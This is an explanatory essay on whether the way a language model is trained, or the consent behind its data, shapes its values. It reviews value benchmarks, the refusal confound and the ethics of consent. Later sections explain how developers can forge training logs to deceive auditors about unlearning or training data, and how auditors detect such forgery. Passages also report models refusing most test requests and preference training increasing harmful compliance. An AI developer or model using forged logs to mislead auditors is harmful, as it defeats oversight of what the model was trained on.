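# Can an AI model's values come from how it is trained, rather than from its data or objective?

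## What a model's values are, and what goes into training it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies train these models on very large collections of writing and offer them to the public as assistants. The assistants differ in what they favour, so given the same awkward request, one puts the user's wishes first and another refuses. Some people think that how a model is built helps to give it good values. On this view, protecting privacy, getting consent from the people whose data is used, or using cleanly sourced data would produce a model with better values. Others reply that these practices make a model more legitimate but do not change its values.

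The dispute concerns two effects, and one practice can have both. A practice shapes a model if it makes the model's dispositions different from what they would otherwise have been. It legitimates a model if it changes whether someone rightfully made the model or may rightfully use it, regardless of its dispositions. Finding out which effect a practice has requires knowing what training does to a model and how to detect a change in its values.

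### How training sets the weights

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It contains billions of numbers, the weights, and these together with the input fix the probability of every possible next token. A training program runs the model on a small batch of examples and computes a number, the loss, that measures how badly the model did. It then works out the gradient, meaning how much the loss would change for a tiny change in each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One step looks like this:

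$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t$$

Here θ stands for the weights, *g* for the gradient on the current batch and η for the step size. Gradient descent repeats this update over many batches. The objective is the loss that training lowers or the reward that it raises.

Developers run this procedure in stages, changing the data and often the objective as they go. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a useful example because the institute released the data and intermediate weights from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining the model to predict the next token on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. The model then trains on a further 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and instructions, and on 50 or 100 billion more that teach it to handle long documents. The result is a base model, which continues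 text but doesn't consistently act as an assistant.

The model acquires the habit in post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to imitate example responses by raising the probability of each one given its request. Preference optimisation, often done with direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring rule rewards them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Olmo 3 relies largely on rewards that a program can check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) divides reinforcement learning between a generator, which produces the responses, and a trainer, which computes the updates from them.

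These later stages are small. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused the Olmo 3 recipe without its reinforcement learning, used 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs for them. Ai2 spent 56 days on its 32-billion-parameter model, about 47 of them building the base model. Commercial developers follow the same broad order. Anthropic pretrained Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, on large and diverse datasets, then gave it substantial post-training meant to align its behaviour with the values in the company's constitution for its models.

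### Values as dispositions

A model's values are its stable dispositions to favour some outcomes or considerations over others, as inferred from its behaviour across many situations. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under the right conditions, so a model can be disposed to protect confidences even when nobody is confiding in it.

Philosophers have long applied the same idea to minds. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a paper on whether AI agents built on language models can have beliefs and desires, uses Robert Stalnaker's 1984 definition, in which an agent desires something if it is disposed to act in ways that would probably bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. Versions of this view that don't appeal to conscious experience hold that a system's other dispositions are enough for it to have desires.

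*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that a stable output policy is not enough to count as a value. On its account, a value must be tied to a system's model of itself and must constrain how the system represents reasons and consequences. An instruction that another prompt could replace does not meet this standard, and current models may well have no values by it. Experiments can still test whether a training practice changes a model's dispositions, whether or not those dispositions count as values. Researchers who run these experiments tend to choose a less demanding definition on purpose. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) define AI values as behavioural traits that a model can express in text. They avoid the standard questionnaires for human values because those presume an agent with coherent preferences about the state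 of the world.

Stability is an important part of the definition, because a change of prompt can greatly change the values a model expresses. *EigenBench* (2025) scored five models, each under five persona prompts (neutral, utilitarian, taoist, empathetic and corporate). The persona explained 79% of the variance in the scores and the underlying model 21%. The model's 21% is evidence of dispositions that persist across prompts. Because the persona's share is so large, a comparison between two models is of little use unless both receive the same prompt.

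Consistent choices can also depend on something other than the value they seem to express. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by tying values to surface features. In its examples, kindness might always appear in formal prose and fairness in casual prose; the test then swapped the styles. According to a summary in the forum discussion *Do LLMs Learn Our Preferences or Just Our Behaviors*, nine models followed the value only 30% of the time on average, worse than chance, although they chose correctly when told which option embodied which value. The task concerned a user's values, not the models' own, but anyone who infers a model's values from its behaviour in too narrow a range of cases could make the same mistake.

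### Stances on value-laden questions

One way to measure values is to ask questions that call for a judgement and record which side the model takes. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, used 550 such questions, 50 on each of 11 topics including immigration, abortion and the death penalty. "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" qualifies; a question about the current immigration rate does not. The model under test writes five answers to each question. A second model, GPT-4o, then assigns each answer a probability of supporting the topic, opposing it or being neutral, and the averages give the model's value on the topic:

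$$v_\theta(T) = \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x \in X_T,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,p(s \mid x, y, T)\,\big]\Big)_{s \,\in\, \{\text{support, neutral, oppose}\}}$$

*T* is the topic, *x* a question from the set *X*<sub>T</sub> on that topic, *y* an answer drawn from the model with weights θ, and *p* the probability that GPT-4o gives to stance *s*. The result is three numbers that add up to one. Suppose a stage of training changes the numbers for immigration from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The model has drifted by −0.2 on support and +0.2 on neutrality. Bhatia and colleagues used these differences to track values through post-training and found that SFT caused most of the change on standard datasets.

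The measure is coarse, as its designers acknowledge. An answer that opposes an immigration policy on economic grounds gets the same label as one that opposes it on cultural grounds. The neutral category is even broader. GPT-4o is instructed to label any answer that avoids taking a stance as neutral, so a careful weighing of both sides gets the same label as a flat statement that an AI has no opinions. The test also relies on direct questions about opinions, and a model's stated opinions on immigration may be a poor guide to how it responds when a user wants help with a visa appeal.

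### Rankings from pairwise choices

Another method tests models with requests that don't mention the values being measured. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write user requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers for each value, from 0 (strongly opposes it) to 6 (strongly favours it). An automated grader then placed the answers of twelve models on those scales.

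Xiaoqing Sun, Arthur Conmy and Josh Engels turned such grades into a ranking for Olmo 3. Their longer account, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, gives the steps. The team used 43,960 of the requests and grouped the fine-grained values into 265 broader ones. Each request became a match between two values, which the value with the higher grade won. A Bradley–Terry model, the kind of formula behind chess ratings, then gave every value a strength *b* such that

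$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_A - b_B)}}$$

*Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* applied the same kind of model to the unmerged values. The fitted strength of "dramatic craft" was 1.73 higher than that of "narrative restraint" for GPT-4.1-mini and 7.10 higher for Grok-4. Ignoring the correction for requests worded to favour one side, these gaps imply that dramatic craft wins about 85% of direct contests between the two values in GPT-4.1-mini and about 99.9% in Grok-4.

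In *VALUEFLOW* (2026), ranking texts against each other gave steadier results than scoring them individually, and the rankings agreed better with human labels. When several language models rated 10,000 texts per value from −10 to 10, the same text could get a strongly negative score from one model and a strongly positive score from another. The Olmo method gets only part of the benefit of ranking, since it derives its wins and losses from 0-to-6 grades.

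Ranking a model's values also assumes that the model has an order of priorities. In *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, the fitted rankings predicted which value would win on held-out requests 88.1% of the time for Grok-4 but only 62.4% for o4-mini, where guessing would give 50%. The rankings carried over to longer conversations for some models and pairs of values but not for others. In *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, Tang, Pan and colleagues experimented with different prompting strategies and concluded that value rankings are not stable. The choice of requests matters too. Zhang and colleagues kept the 43,960 requests because the twelve models disagreed sharply on them, so the requests are a poor sample of ordinary use.

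### The refusal confound

Many value scores largely track how often a model refuses. In one example, a user who claimed to be helping the police with a cold case asked how investigators recover deleted files from a suspect's hard drive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to give technical guidance, and the grader gave the refusal 2 out of 6 for "legal justice" and 0 out of 6 for "experience sharing". A ranking that counts only which grade is higher puts legal justice above experience sharing for this answer, even though the answer withheld help from the investigation.

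For some values, such as intellectual property rights, the top-scoring answers are consistently refusals. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* calculated the share of top-scoring answers that were refusals for every value in the test and compared it with how the twelve models ranked the values. This share correlated strongly with higher rankings by Claude models and with lower rankings by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The requests in the test tend to draw refusals, and Zhang and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than 10% of them.

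The confound also affects changes over training. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels attribute most of the apparent change in Olmo's values during preference optimisation to the model becoming less likely to refuse. Ai2 describes separate experiments by the interpretability company Goodfire that fit this reading. In them, preference training made Olmo more likely to comply with harmful requests, and Goodfire traced part of the effect to pairs whose preferred response encouraged compliance.

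Sun and colleagues tried to remove the problem by generating requests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not refuse and scales that contained no refusals. The link with refusal weakened but persisted, because a model that shows one cautious value tends to show the others. Refusing less is a real change in disposition and can be important, but a table of 265 scores can make this one change look like dozens.

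Human judges often disagree about which values a response expresses. When Arora and colleagues asked three people to mark the values present in each of a large set of responses, the three had no value in common for 46% of them. The annotators confirmed 99% of the automatic labels for violence but only 38% of those for empathy, possibly because people expect empathy from every assistant and stop noticing it.

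### The ingredients of a training run

To say which part of training changed a model's values, one has to separate the parts.

| Ingredient | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data content | The text or other material the model trains on | Olmo 3's 2.1 million SFT examples |
| Objective | The quantity training pushes up or down, with any penalty terms | Error in predicting the next token |
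| Starting weights | Random numbers, or the weights of an earlier model | A base model, at the start of SFT |
| Optimiser and order | The rule for each step, its size, and the sequence of examples | The AdamW optimiser; a shuffle fixed by a random seed |
| Constraints on the steps | Limits on gradients, or noise added to them | Clipping a gradient that exceeds a set size |
| Later edits | Changes to the weights after a run | Merging the weights of two runs |
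| Rights over the data | Consent, licences and ownership | The terms on which a publisher supplied its archive |

The training procedure consists of the model's starting weights, the optimiser, the order of the data, any constraints on training and any later edits to the model. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the outcome, usually by clipping gradients and adding noise to them. Machine unlearning is a later edit that tries to remove something the model has learned. Developers also routinely merge models. For example, Ai2 ran the mid-training stage of its largest Olmo 3 model twice in parallel and merged the results.

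The formula for a training step has no term for rights over the data, so two copies of an essay produce the same gradient even if the author licensed one and a scraper took the other. Rights are part of a text's provenance, which covers who or what produced it, when, and under what terms the developer obtained it. Rights can still affect the weights through another ingredient, such as the data content, which changes if a developer drops every text that lacks permission.

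Some cases sit near a border. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for straying from the model's earlier behaviour. In the notation of *Value Drifts*, the quantity to minimise is

$$-\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where *r* is the reward, the second term measures the distance from a reference model, and β sets the weight of the penalty. It acts as a leash on training, but it is part of what training minimises and so belongs to the objective. For the same reason a switch from this method to DPO on identical preference pairs changes the objective along with the algorithm. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, belongs to the optimiser when AdamW applies it directly in the step, and to the objective when a developer writes it into the loss. A prompt that a developer adds to the examples during training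 is text the model trains on, so it belongs to the data.

Training data is also harder to hold fixed in reinforcement learning, because the model writes the responses it is trained on. Any change to the optimiser changes the model, which then writes different responses. Holding the data fixed can therefore only mean using the same prompts and scoring rule.

### Holding data and objective fixed

To test whether a training procedure shapes values, an experimenter holds the data and objective fixed, changes one other ingredient of training, and measures value-laden behaviour in the resulting models. Both models must answer the same questions under the same prompts. The experimenter also counts refusals separately to check whether a broad shift in scores reflects more than a change in compliance. The difference between the models must exceed the difference between runs that vary only in their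 random seed, since otherwise it may be ordinary variation in training.

Published settings make this kind of control feasible. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) used OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Its mid-training run began from the weights at step 1,907,359 of Ai2's pretraining, with the optimiser's saved state, a data order fixed by seed 42, a weight decay of 0.1 and a gradient clip of 1.0. The treated model and its control then went through post-training with the same settings. A test of procedure must keep the data identical and change only one of those settings.

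Controlled comparisons are expensive because they need at least two training runs, and Ettinger and colleagues put the computing for their 32-billion-parameter model at $2.75 million. Experimenters therefore mostly work with small models or the cheaper later stages of training. *Value Drifts* covers only post-training, on models of three to eight billion parameters, so it cannot show how much the training procedure matters during pretraining, when a model sees nearly all of its data.

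## The claim that a rightly built model comes to value the right things

A writer called kimty makes one of the most direct statements of the claim in a February 2026 essay, produced with six AI agents in a project named the Language Forest. Kimty argues that developers took nearly all their training data without asking the people who wrote it, and that models absorb this attitude during training. Kimty credits an agent running on a DeepSeek model with the central idea that when developers take data without consent, "the model learns that taking without consent is normal." Every gradient update supposedly reinforces the lesson.

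On this view, safety training comes too late. Kimty compares it to teaching manners to someone who is still holding a stolen wallet, and calls the accumulated damage "Structural Moral Debt", after technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that make software fragile later. According to Kimty, the symptoms include models that state falsehoods confidently when they should admit uncertainty, are easy to prompt into harmful output, and treat people transactionally. Kimty proposes treating training data as a commons. Developers would credit contributors, repay them, give them a say in how the data is used, and let them opt in or out for a single work, a whole body of work or a limited period.

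The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Developers took most training text without its writers' consent.
2. Training transmits to the model the way developers obtained the text, as well as what the text says.
3. A model trained on text taken without consent therefore becomes disposed to disregard consent.
4. Training on text that people gave willingly would produce a disposition to respect it.

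The claim is weakest in explaining how the way a model is built would shape its values. Kimty says this happens through gradient updates, but a gradient depends on the words in a text, not on who has rights over them. Suppose an author writes that companies should always ask before using people's work, and a developer scrapes the piece against her wishes. The developer has wronged her, but training on her piece still makes the model more likely to produce arguments for asking permission.

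Consent could also affect the weights less directly, through the content of the training data. Asking permission changes which texts a developer gets, and a model can learn about its own origins if the data includes reports of scraping. Kimty touches on the second possibility in suggesting that future systems may recognise the injustice of how they were made.

The last step also needs its own support, because asking permission to use text might teach a model nothing, even if taking text without asking taught it to disregard consent. The symptoms would count as evidence only if models trained on willingly given text lacked them, and kimty offers no such model for comparison.

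### What the Language Forest varied

Kimty presents the Language Forest as early evidence that AI systems built on reciprocity behave differently from those built on extraction. The Forest's six agents run on models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. They choose their own actions within a budget, deliberate in a body called the Faerie Court, and can end any interaction with the word "sunbeam". Kimty reports that the agents ratified amendments to a constitution and developed their own greeting and jokes. One agent, Quinn, which runs on a model with eight billion weights, chose a name, pronouns and a role within 24 hours of arriving.

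The companies had finished training these models before the project began. During the project, kimty varied how a person treated them in use, through their instructions, their permissions and who they interacted with. The essay describes no further training, so we can't tell from the agents' behaviour how obtaining data differently would have affected the weights.

If anything, the reports count against the claim. kimty says almost all current systems come from data taken without consent, which would include these six. A debt built into their structure should have shown up in the Forest, yet kimty describes them as cooperative and playful. A defender could reply that good treatment overcame the debt, but then how developers obtained the data matters less than the essay says.

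Prompts are a simpler explanation for the agents' behaviour. In *EigenBench*, personas influenced the value scores far more than the choice of model did, and the Forest gives its agents roles and rituals. Kimty did not test the same models without those roles and rituals. Kimty also curated the project, and the agents helped write the essay about their own behaviour.

The essay also uses "consent" to mean both a writer's agreement to the use of her text and an agent's ability to refuse a request or leave. These are independent, since a developer could give an exit word to a model trained on pirated books or withhold one from a model trained only on licensed work. Evidence that the exit word changes behaviour therefore has no bearing on whether the writers' agreement does.

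### Related proposals and what they claim

Other writers who want developers to treat contributors better generally claim less about the resulting models. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier has long argued for "data dignity", the idea that digital material should stay connected to the people who made it. *There Is No A.I.* (Lanier, 2023) describes how people could be paid for what they contribute. If someone asked a model for an animated film about talking cats, a calculation would identify which painters, voice actors and writers had mattered most to the result.

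Lanier connects data dignity to how models behave. If a chatbot seems manipulative or mean, he writes in The New Yorker, developers could trace the behaviour to the examples it came from, perhaps a soap opera, and adjust the model's inputs. His USC Annenberg piece, *Artificial Intelligence gets better when you turn it upside down*, proposes ways to turn off the influence of malicious, incompetent or useless sources. In both cases the improvement comes from changing the data, and provenance records help developers find what to change. Keeping records and paying contributors would not bring this improvement if the data stayed the same. Payment could have an indirect effect, since Lanier expects it to encourage people to create material that models lack, such as virtual worlds.

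The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group's *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020) came out of two workshops in Hawaiʻi in 2019. Its contributors reject the idea of a single Indigenous perspective, so its essays, stories and guidelines don't share one thesis. Under its seven guidelines, developers should work with specific communities, recognise that every technology expresses a culture, and respect communities' control over their data. Much of this concerns who decides and who benefits. One guideline does bear on behaviour, because it makes understanding and encoding the relationships between humans and non-humans a primary design goal. Designers would have to build that in deliberately, and obtaining data with permission would not achieve it.

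In *How to Build Anything Ethically*, her contribution to the paper, the artist Suzanne Kite uses the steps for building a Lakota sweat lodge as a guide to building a computer. Builders consult knowledge keepers, identify everyone the device will affect, compensate those who supply its raw materials, and plan for its disposal. Kite writes that AI "cannot be made ethically until its physical components are made ethically." This standard covers how people make the device and how it affects the communities and land involved, but mining the metal fairly doesn't change the calculations a processor performs.

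The position paper also shows how hard it can be to make a product reflect the good process behind it. An all-Indigenous team built a prototype app, Hua Kiʻi, to recognise objects and supply the Hawaiian words for them. The team organised its work around respect and reciprocity, but it had to use software modules based on non-Indigenous patterns of language use, and digital dictionaries that were often flawed products of colonial history. Kite's later work avoids some of these problems by starting from new data. ArtReview's *Kite When Dreams Become Datasets* describes a performance in which she uses her body and braids to create a Lakȟóta dataset for the software to learn from. Her control over the data affects the software by determining what the data contains.

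Writing on consentful technology is further still from kimty's claim. *Building Consentful Tech* (Lee and Toliver, 2017) extends ideas about consent from physical bodies to personal data. It adapts Planned Parenthood's definition of consent as freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. A consentful app uses only data that people have given it directly, which rules out scraping. Lee and Toliver suggest differential privacy as one way to reduce the risk to sensitive data. They hope that such technology will help create a culture in which people routinely ask for consent. That hope is about the people who build and use technology, and they make no prediction about the dispositions of the software.

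### Three readings of the claim

These proposals differ over what building a model well is supposed to achieve. The claim that a well-built model will have good values can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

| Reading | What it asserts | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The practice gives the model different dispositions | Comparing models trained with and without the practice |
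| Constitutive | Designing a system for a value is part of what makes the system embody it | The designers' aims, and what the system does in proper use |
| Normative | The practice makes it rightful to build or use the model | The rights and duties of the people involved |

Kimty's argument is a prediction about how models will behave, so it depends on the causal reading, the only one in which a practice shapes a model. In the normative reading, the practice makes the model legitimate, which could be true even of a model with dreadful dispositions. A phrase such as "ethical AI" covers all three readings, so a good argument for one can easily be mistaken for an argument for another.

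### Embodied values

The constitutive reading comes from the philosophy of technology. Some philosophers in that field deny that artefacts carry values at all, but one account holds that an artefact embodies a value if someone designed it for that value and if using it properly serves the value because of that design. On this account, a sea dike embodies safety. A bread knife does not embody killing, even though it can kill, because nobody designed it for that. A badly designed pacemaker does not embody well-being, because it fails to deliver the well-being its designers intended.

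This account has more difficulty with side effects. A recommender system may steadily push its users into echo chambers even though its designers only wanted to serve them. On this account, the system does not embody disrespect for truth, but its designers acquire a duty to redesign it. Removing the requirement of intention would avoid this awkward answer, but it would also imply that a bread knife embodies killing.

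The values a model embodies in this sense can differ from those it is disposed to act on. If a hospital uses differential privacy to train a chatbot on patients' records, the system embodies privacy, as a dike embodies safety, because the hospital designed it to protect privacy and it does. Yet the same chatbot might explain to a user how to read a partner's messages. Conversely, an artificial agent that picks up its values from its surroundings may act on them reliably, but on this account it embodies none of them at first, because no designer put them there.

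Consent fits the account less easily than privacy does. For an object to embody a value, the reasons for approving of it must come from the object itself. If a man promises a vase to a friend, he has a reason to keep it safe, but the reason comes from the promise and would apply equally to an ugly vase. Similarly, authors' permission to train on their books gives people a reason to approve of the model, but that reason comes from an agreement outside the model. A larger system could still embody respect for consent, because the account also covers arrangements of software, people and rules, which might include a working procedure for authors to withdraw their books.

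### What consent changes

The normative reading depends on what consent does. The relevant kind, which philosophers call permissive consent, releases people from duties (Dougherty, *Consent*, 2021). In Hallie Liberto's example, a person who consents to a visitor entering her home permits what would otherwise be trespass. IAI's *The limits of consent* gives the example of tattooing, which is a serious assault if the person has not agreed to it and a valued service if they have. The agreement changes what the tattooist is allowed to do, even if the ink is the same.

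In *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996), the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd named this power to create and remove obligations simply by deciding to. Her later paper, *The Normative Force of Consent*, describes several accounts of how it works. On some, consent only stops a person from complaining afterwards about an act that may remain a serious wrong. On others, it removes the obligation itself, so that the act no longer wrongs the person who agreed, though it may still not be moral overall.

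If a novelist licenses her book to an AI developer, the developer no longer wrongs her by training on it. But anyone she libelled in the book still has a complaint, and so does anyone the model harms. Likewise, training on a pamphlet written to encourage contempt for foreigners makes such contempt more likely, even if its author gave permission.

Consent also doesn't always make an act legitimate. On Michelle Dempsey's account, consent creates a permission, which transforms an act only if the person acting takes it up. It doesn't transform the act of someone who is insensitive to whether the other person consents. A developer who would have scraped every book regardless of refusals may therefore wrong even the writers who were happy to take part. The digital rights group Coding Rights asks whether the principle of consent sometimes only serves to legitimize abuses. Lee and Toliver have a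 similar worry about people who hand over data because they can't otherwise get a necessary service.

When authors' refusals change the training text, the model's dispositions could become better or worse, depending on how the remaining text differs from what the developer would otherwise have used.

### Raising a model

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) make a more detailed causal proposal in *From Model Training to Model Raising*. They object that developers align a model with human values only after making it capable. They consider this superficial and argue that users can easily get round values added so late. They propose to bring a model up somewhat as parents bring up a child, with values present from the first training token. This is largely a change to the data rather than to the training procedure, since they describe the components of their proposal as "all centered around redesigning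 the training corpus".

Aydin and colleagues would rewrite the training text as the experience of a single narrator. The text of *Moby Dick*, for example, would follow a line in which the narrator sits down to read the book. Facts about forestry might come from a kind grandfather who also talks about stewardship, and scripted conversations would show the narrator talking with teachers, friends and family. They expect the model to develop a stable "I" that ties its knowledge and skills to its values, making it harder to turn the skills against the values.

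This could at least affect the weights, because the model would train on different words, but it is uncertain how strong the effect would be. When one sentence of framing precedes a long novel, nearly all of the training signal still comes from the novel, so much would depend on the longer additions, such as the narrator's reflections on what it has read. Aydin and colleagues suggest that an existing aligned model could do the rewriting, and they expect the new model to take on that teacher's values in a sturdier form. The new model would learn those values from the text the teacher writes, so they would again come from data.

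The mechanism does not depend on whether writers gave permission for their work to be used. Aydin and colleagues note in passing that today's training data includes authors "willing or unwilling", but they object to the mixture because it gives a model no consistent perspective. A developer could carry out their whole programme on scraped books. A developer who paid for every book but trained on them in the usual way would satisfy much of what kimty asks for and none of what Aydin and colleagues ask for.

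Of Aydin and colleagues' proposals, only the one for ordering the data concerns the training procedure. Developers usually shuffle training text at random. Aydin and colleagues would instead move from the simple to the complex, beginning with definitions of honesty, continuing with historical cases of corruption and ending with ethical dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law. The same documents could be used in either order. Their call for an early commitment to values is also partly about timing, but they would achieve it by designing the text to reflect those values from the start.

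Comparing a raised model with an ordinary one would therefore mix the effects of the new text with those of the new order. Separating them would require training two models on the same rewritten corpus, one in the planned order and one in shuffled order. Aydin and colleagues present their ideas as suggestions and report no experiments.

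## Whether a model's history matters once its weights are fixed

Kimty treats the way developers obtain text as something a model absorbs during training. The main argument against this is that it could only happen through the model's weights:

1. Together with the input, a model's weights fix the probabilities of its outputs.
2. A model's history affects its behaviour only by affecting its weights or its input.
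3. A fact that alters no training update alters no weights.
4. Such a fact therefore cannot shape the model's values.

Premise 1 describes how a language model works. Small rounding differences can occur because graphics processors (GPUs) add long lists of numbers in varying orders, and the order affects the rounding. Those differences depend on the machine running the model, not on who owned the training text.

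Premise 2 says that the weights and the input screen off everything earlier. If θ stands for the weights, *x* for the input, *y* for an output and *H* for the model's history, then

$$P(y \mid x, \theta, H) = P(y \mid x, \theta)$$

Once someone knows a model's weights and input, learning its history doesn't change the probability of any output, because the history can affect the output only through the weights and the input. If a developer gives the model a search tool, anything it finds about its own origins arrives as input. That may change what it does in one conversation, but its stable dispositions depend on the weights.

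Premise 3 follows from the formula for a training step. Adding up all *T* steps of a simple run gives

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 - \eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} g_t$$

The first gradient depends on the starting weights and the first batch. If a fact changes neither, the weights are the same after one step, so the second gradient is also the same, and so on to the end of the run. Strictly, the premise should also mention the starting weights and later edits, since a developer could change the model through either.

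The argument applies only to facts about a model's history that make no difference to its weights. Differential privacy, unlearning and authors' refusals can all change the weights, and only experiments can show how those changes affect a model's values.

### Two copies of one corpus

Suppose two developers each train a model on the same million books. One has a signed licence from every author, and the other downloaded the collection from a pirate site. The files match byte for byte, and both developers use the same program, random seed and type of GPU, so every gradient is the same and the two runs end with the same weights. If a user asks whether it is all right to download a film without paying, any given answer is equally likely from either model.

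According to kimty's account, the model trained on pirated text should have learned that taking without asking is normal. If it did, the model trained on licensed text also learned this, because both were trained on the same words.

Exact repetition of this kind is possible, at least on a small scale. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, trained small networks, reran each step from the saved weights and measured how far the results differed. GPU software normally runs quick tests to choose the fastest way of doing each calculation, which can change the order of the additions. Reruns of a small image classifier on the same GPU differed by about 10⁻⁸ with this feature on and were identical with it off. Results from two different types of GPU still differed by about 10⁻⁶.

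Such errors build up over a run and can lead to very different final weights, as Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) note in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. If the two developers used different machines, their models could end up with different weights. Two licensed runs on those machines would also differ, so the hardware would be the cause.

In practice, the licensed books might include a copyright page that the pirated copies lack, so the two corpora would differ. Developers who pirate books might also take less care over safety training, so that their models behave worse on average. The careless safety training would then explain the difference in behavior, and it would have the same effect on a model trained on licensed books.

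The licence still matters to the authors and makes the first model legitimate, though it didn't shape that model. A court might order the second developer to delete its model and leave the first developer alone, even though no test could tell the two models apart.

### Reaching the same weights from different data

Researchers have also asked whether different training data can lead to the same weights. If so, nobody can tell from the weights alone which data a developer used. This matters to people who want proof that a company never trained on their work or has removed the work's influence.

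Thudi and colleagues start from a training log, which records the weights at each step and the batch that produced the next ones. An auditor checks the log by rerunning each step and seeing whether the result is close enough to the next recorded weights. To forge a log, a developer keeps the recorded weights and swaps the batches. Write *U*(θ, *B*) for the weights that one step on batch *B* produces from weights θ. A dataset *D′* forges a dataset *D* with tolerance ε if, for every log of training on *D*, each batch has a substitute *B̃* from *D′* such that

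$$\lVert \theta_{t+1} - U(\theta_t, \tilde{B}_t) \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

The proof that such substitutes exist relies on the fact that a training step averages over its batch, and averages of large samples vary little. Suppose that a step on one randomly chosen example has mean result μ and total variance σ². A step on *b* examples has the same mean and a variance of σ²/*b*, so Chebyshev's inequality gives

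$$P\big(\lVert U(\theta, B) - \mu \rVert \ge \varepsilon\big) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}$$

If σ² is 1, ε is 0.1 and each batch has 10,000 examples, the chance that a batch is 0.1 or more from the mean is at most 1%. Two batches that are both within ε of the mean are within 2ε of each other, so either can replace the other. For runs of limited length, the chance that every step has a substitute batch approaches 1 as the batches grow.

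The proof assumes that both datasets are random samples from the same source. It suggests that one large set of news articles could replace another, but not that a collection of kind advice could replace a collection of threats.

Thudi and colleagues also forged individual training steps for a small network that recognises handwritten digits. To remove one image from the log, they drew many random batches without it and kept the one whose step came closest to the recorded weights. With batches of 1,000 images, the error was about 10⁻⁶. It stayed below 10⁻⁴ even when they drew the substitutes from only 1,000 images, about a sixtieth of the dataset. A developer could therefore claim to have removed an example's influence when it hadn't changed any weights. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can prove removal only by letting outsiders audit the algorithm it ran.

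Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, showed how developers could use forging to dispute claims about their training data. An outsider can sometimes infer from a model's behaviour that it was trained on a particular record. The developer can reply with a forged log that omits the record, showing that the model could have come from other data. Kong and colleagues produced such logs for at least 98.8% of the images in the digit dataset and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The method failed for outliers, which differ too much from the rest of the data.

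### The limits of forging

Whether a forgery passes depends on how much error the auditor accepts. Suliman and colleagues argue that an informed auditor would accept no more than the hardware's ordinary noise. When they replaced a whole batch, the forged step's error was at least 10,000 times that noise at standard precision and about 100 times at the coarsest precision they tried. When they replaced only one image in a large batch, the error sometimes came close to the noise, but not consistently throughout training.

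An auditor with the original machine and settings could be even stricter and accept no error. In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), Teodora Baluta and colleagues gave conditions under which a training step provably has no exact forgery. An auditor can check these conditions quickly on saved weights, and every checkpoint the team sampled met them. Baluta has presented the test as a way for courts to settle artists' claims that companies trained on their work.

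Baluta's team analysed substitutes drawn from the existing dataset, so Suliman and colleagues asked whether made-up examples could work better. They proved that in a fully connected network with standard labels, no single example has an exact forgery. A batch of examples can have infinitely many exact forgeries if its pixels may take any value. Finding one whose pixels are all whole numbers from 0 to 255, as in a real image, is much harder, and they suspect that no computer could do it in a reasonable time.

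Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how rare forgeries are. Their simplest case is linear regression, in which a model multiplies the features *x* of an example by weights *w*, adds up the results and compares the total with a label *y*. The gradient is the error times the features:

$$g = (w \cdot x - y)\,x$$

For instance, if the weights are (1, 1), the model predicts 3 for an example with features (1, 2) and label 1, so the error is 2 and the gradient is (2, 4). For another example, with features (2, 4) and label 5, the model predicts 6. The error is 1 and the gradient is again (2, 4), so the second example is an exact forgery of the first.

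The features of any exact forgery must be a multiple of the original features, and that multiple determines the label. The exact forgeries therefore lie on curves, which have zero volume in the space of possible examples. If the model also learns a constant term, the only exact forgery is the original example itself.

Accepting some error gives the forgeries a volume. For a broad class of smooth models, Dixit and colleagues show that this volume is at most a constant times

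$$\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2}$$

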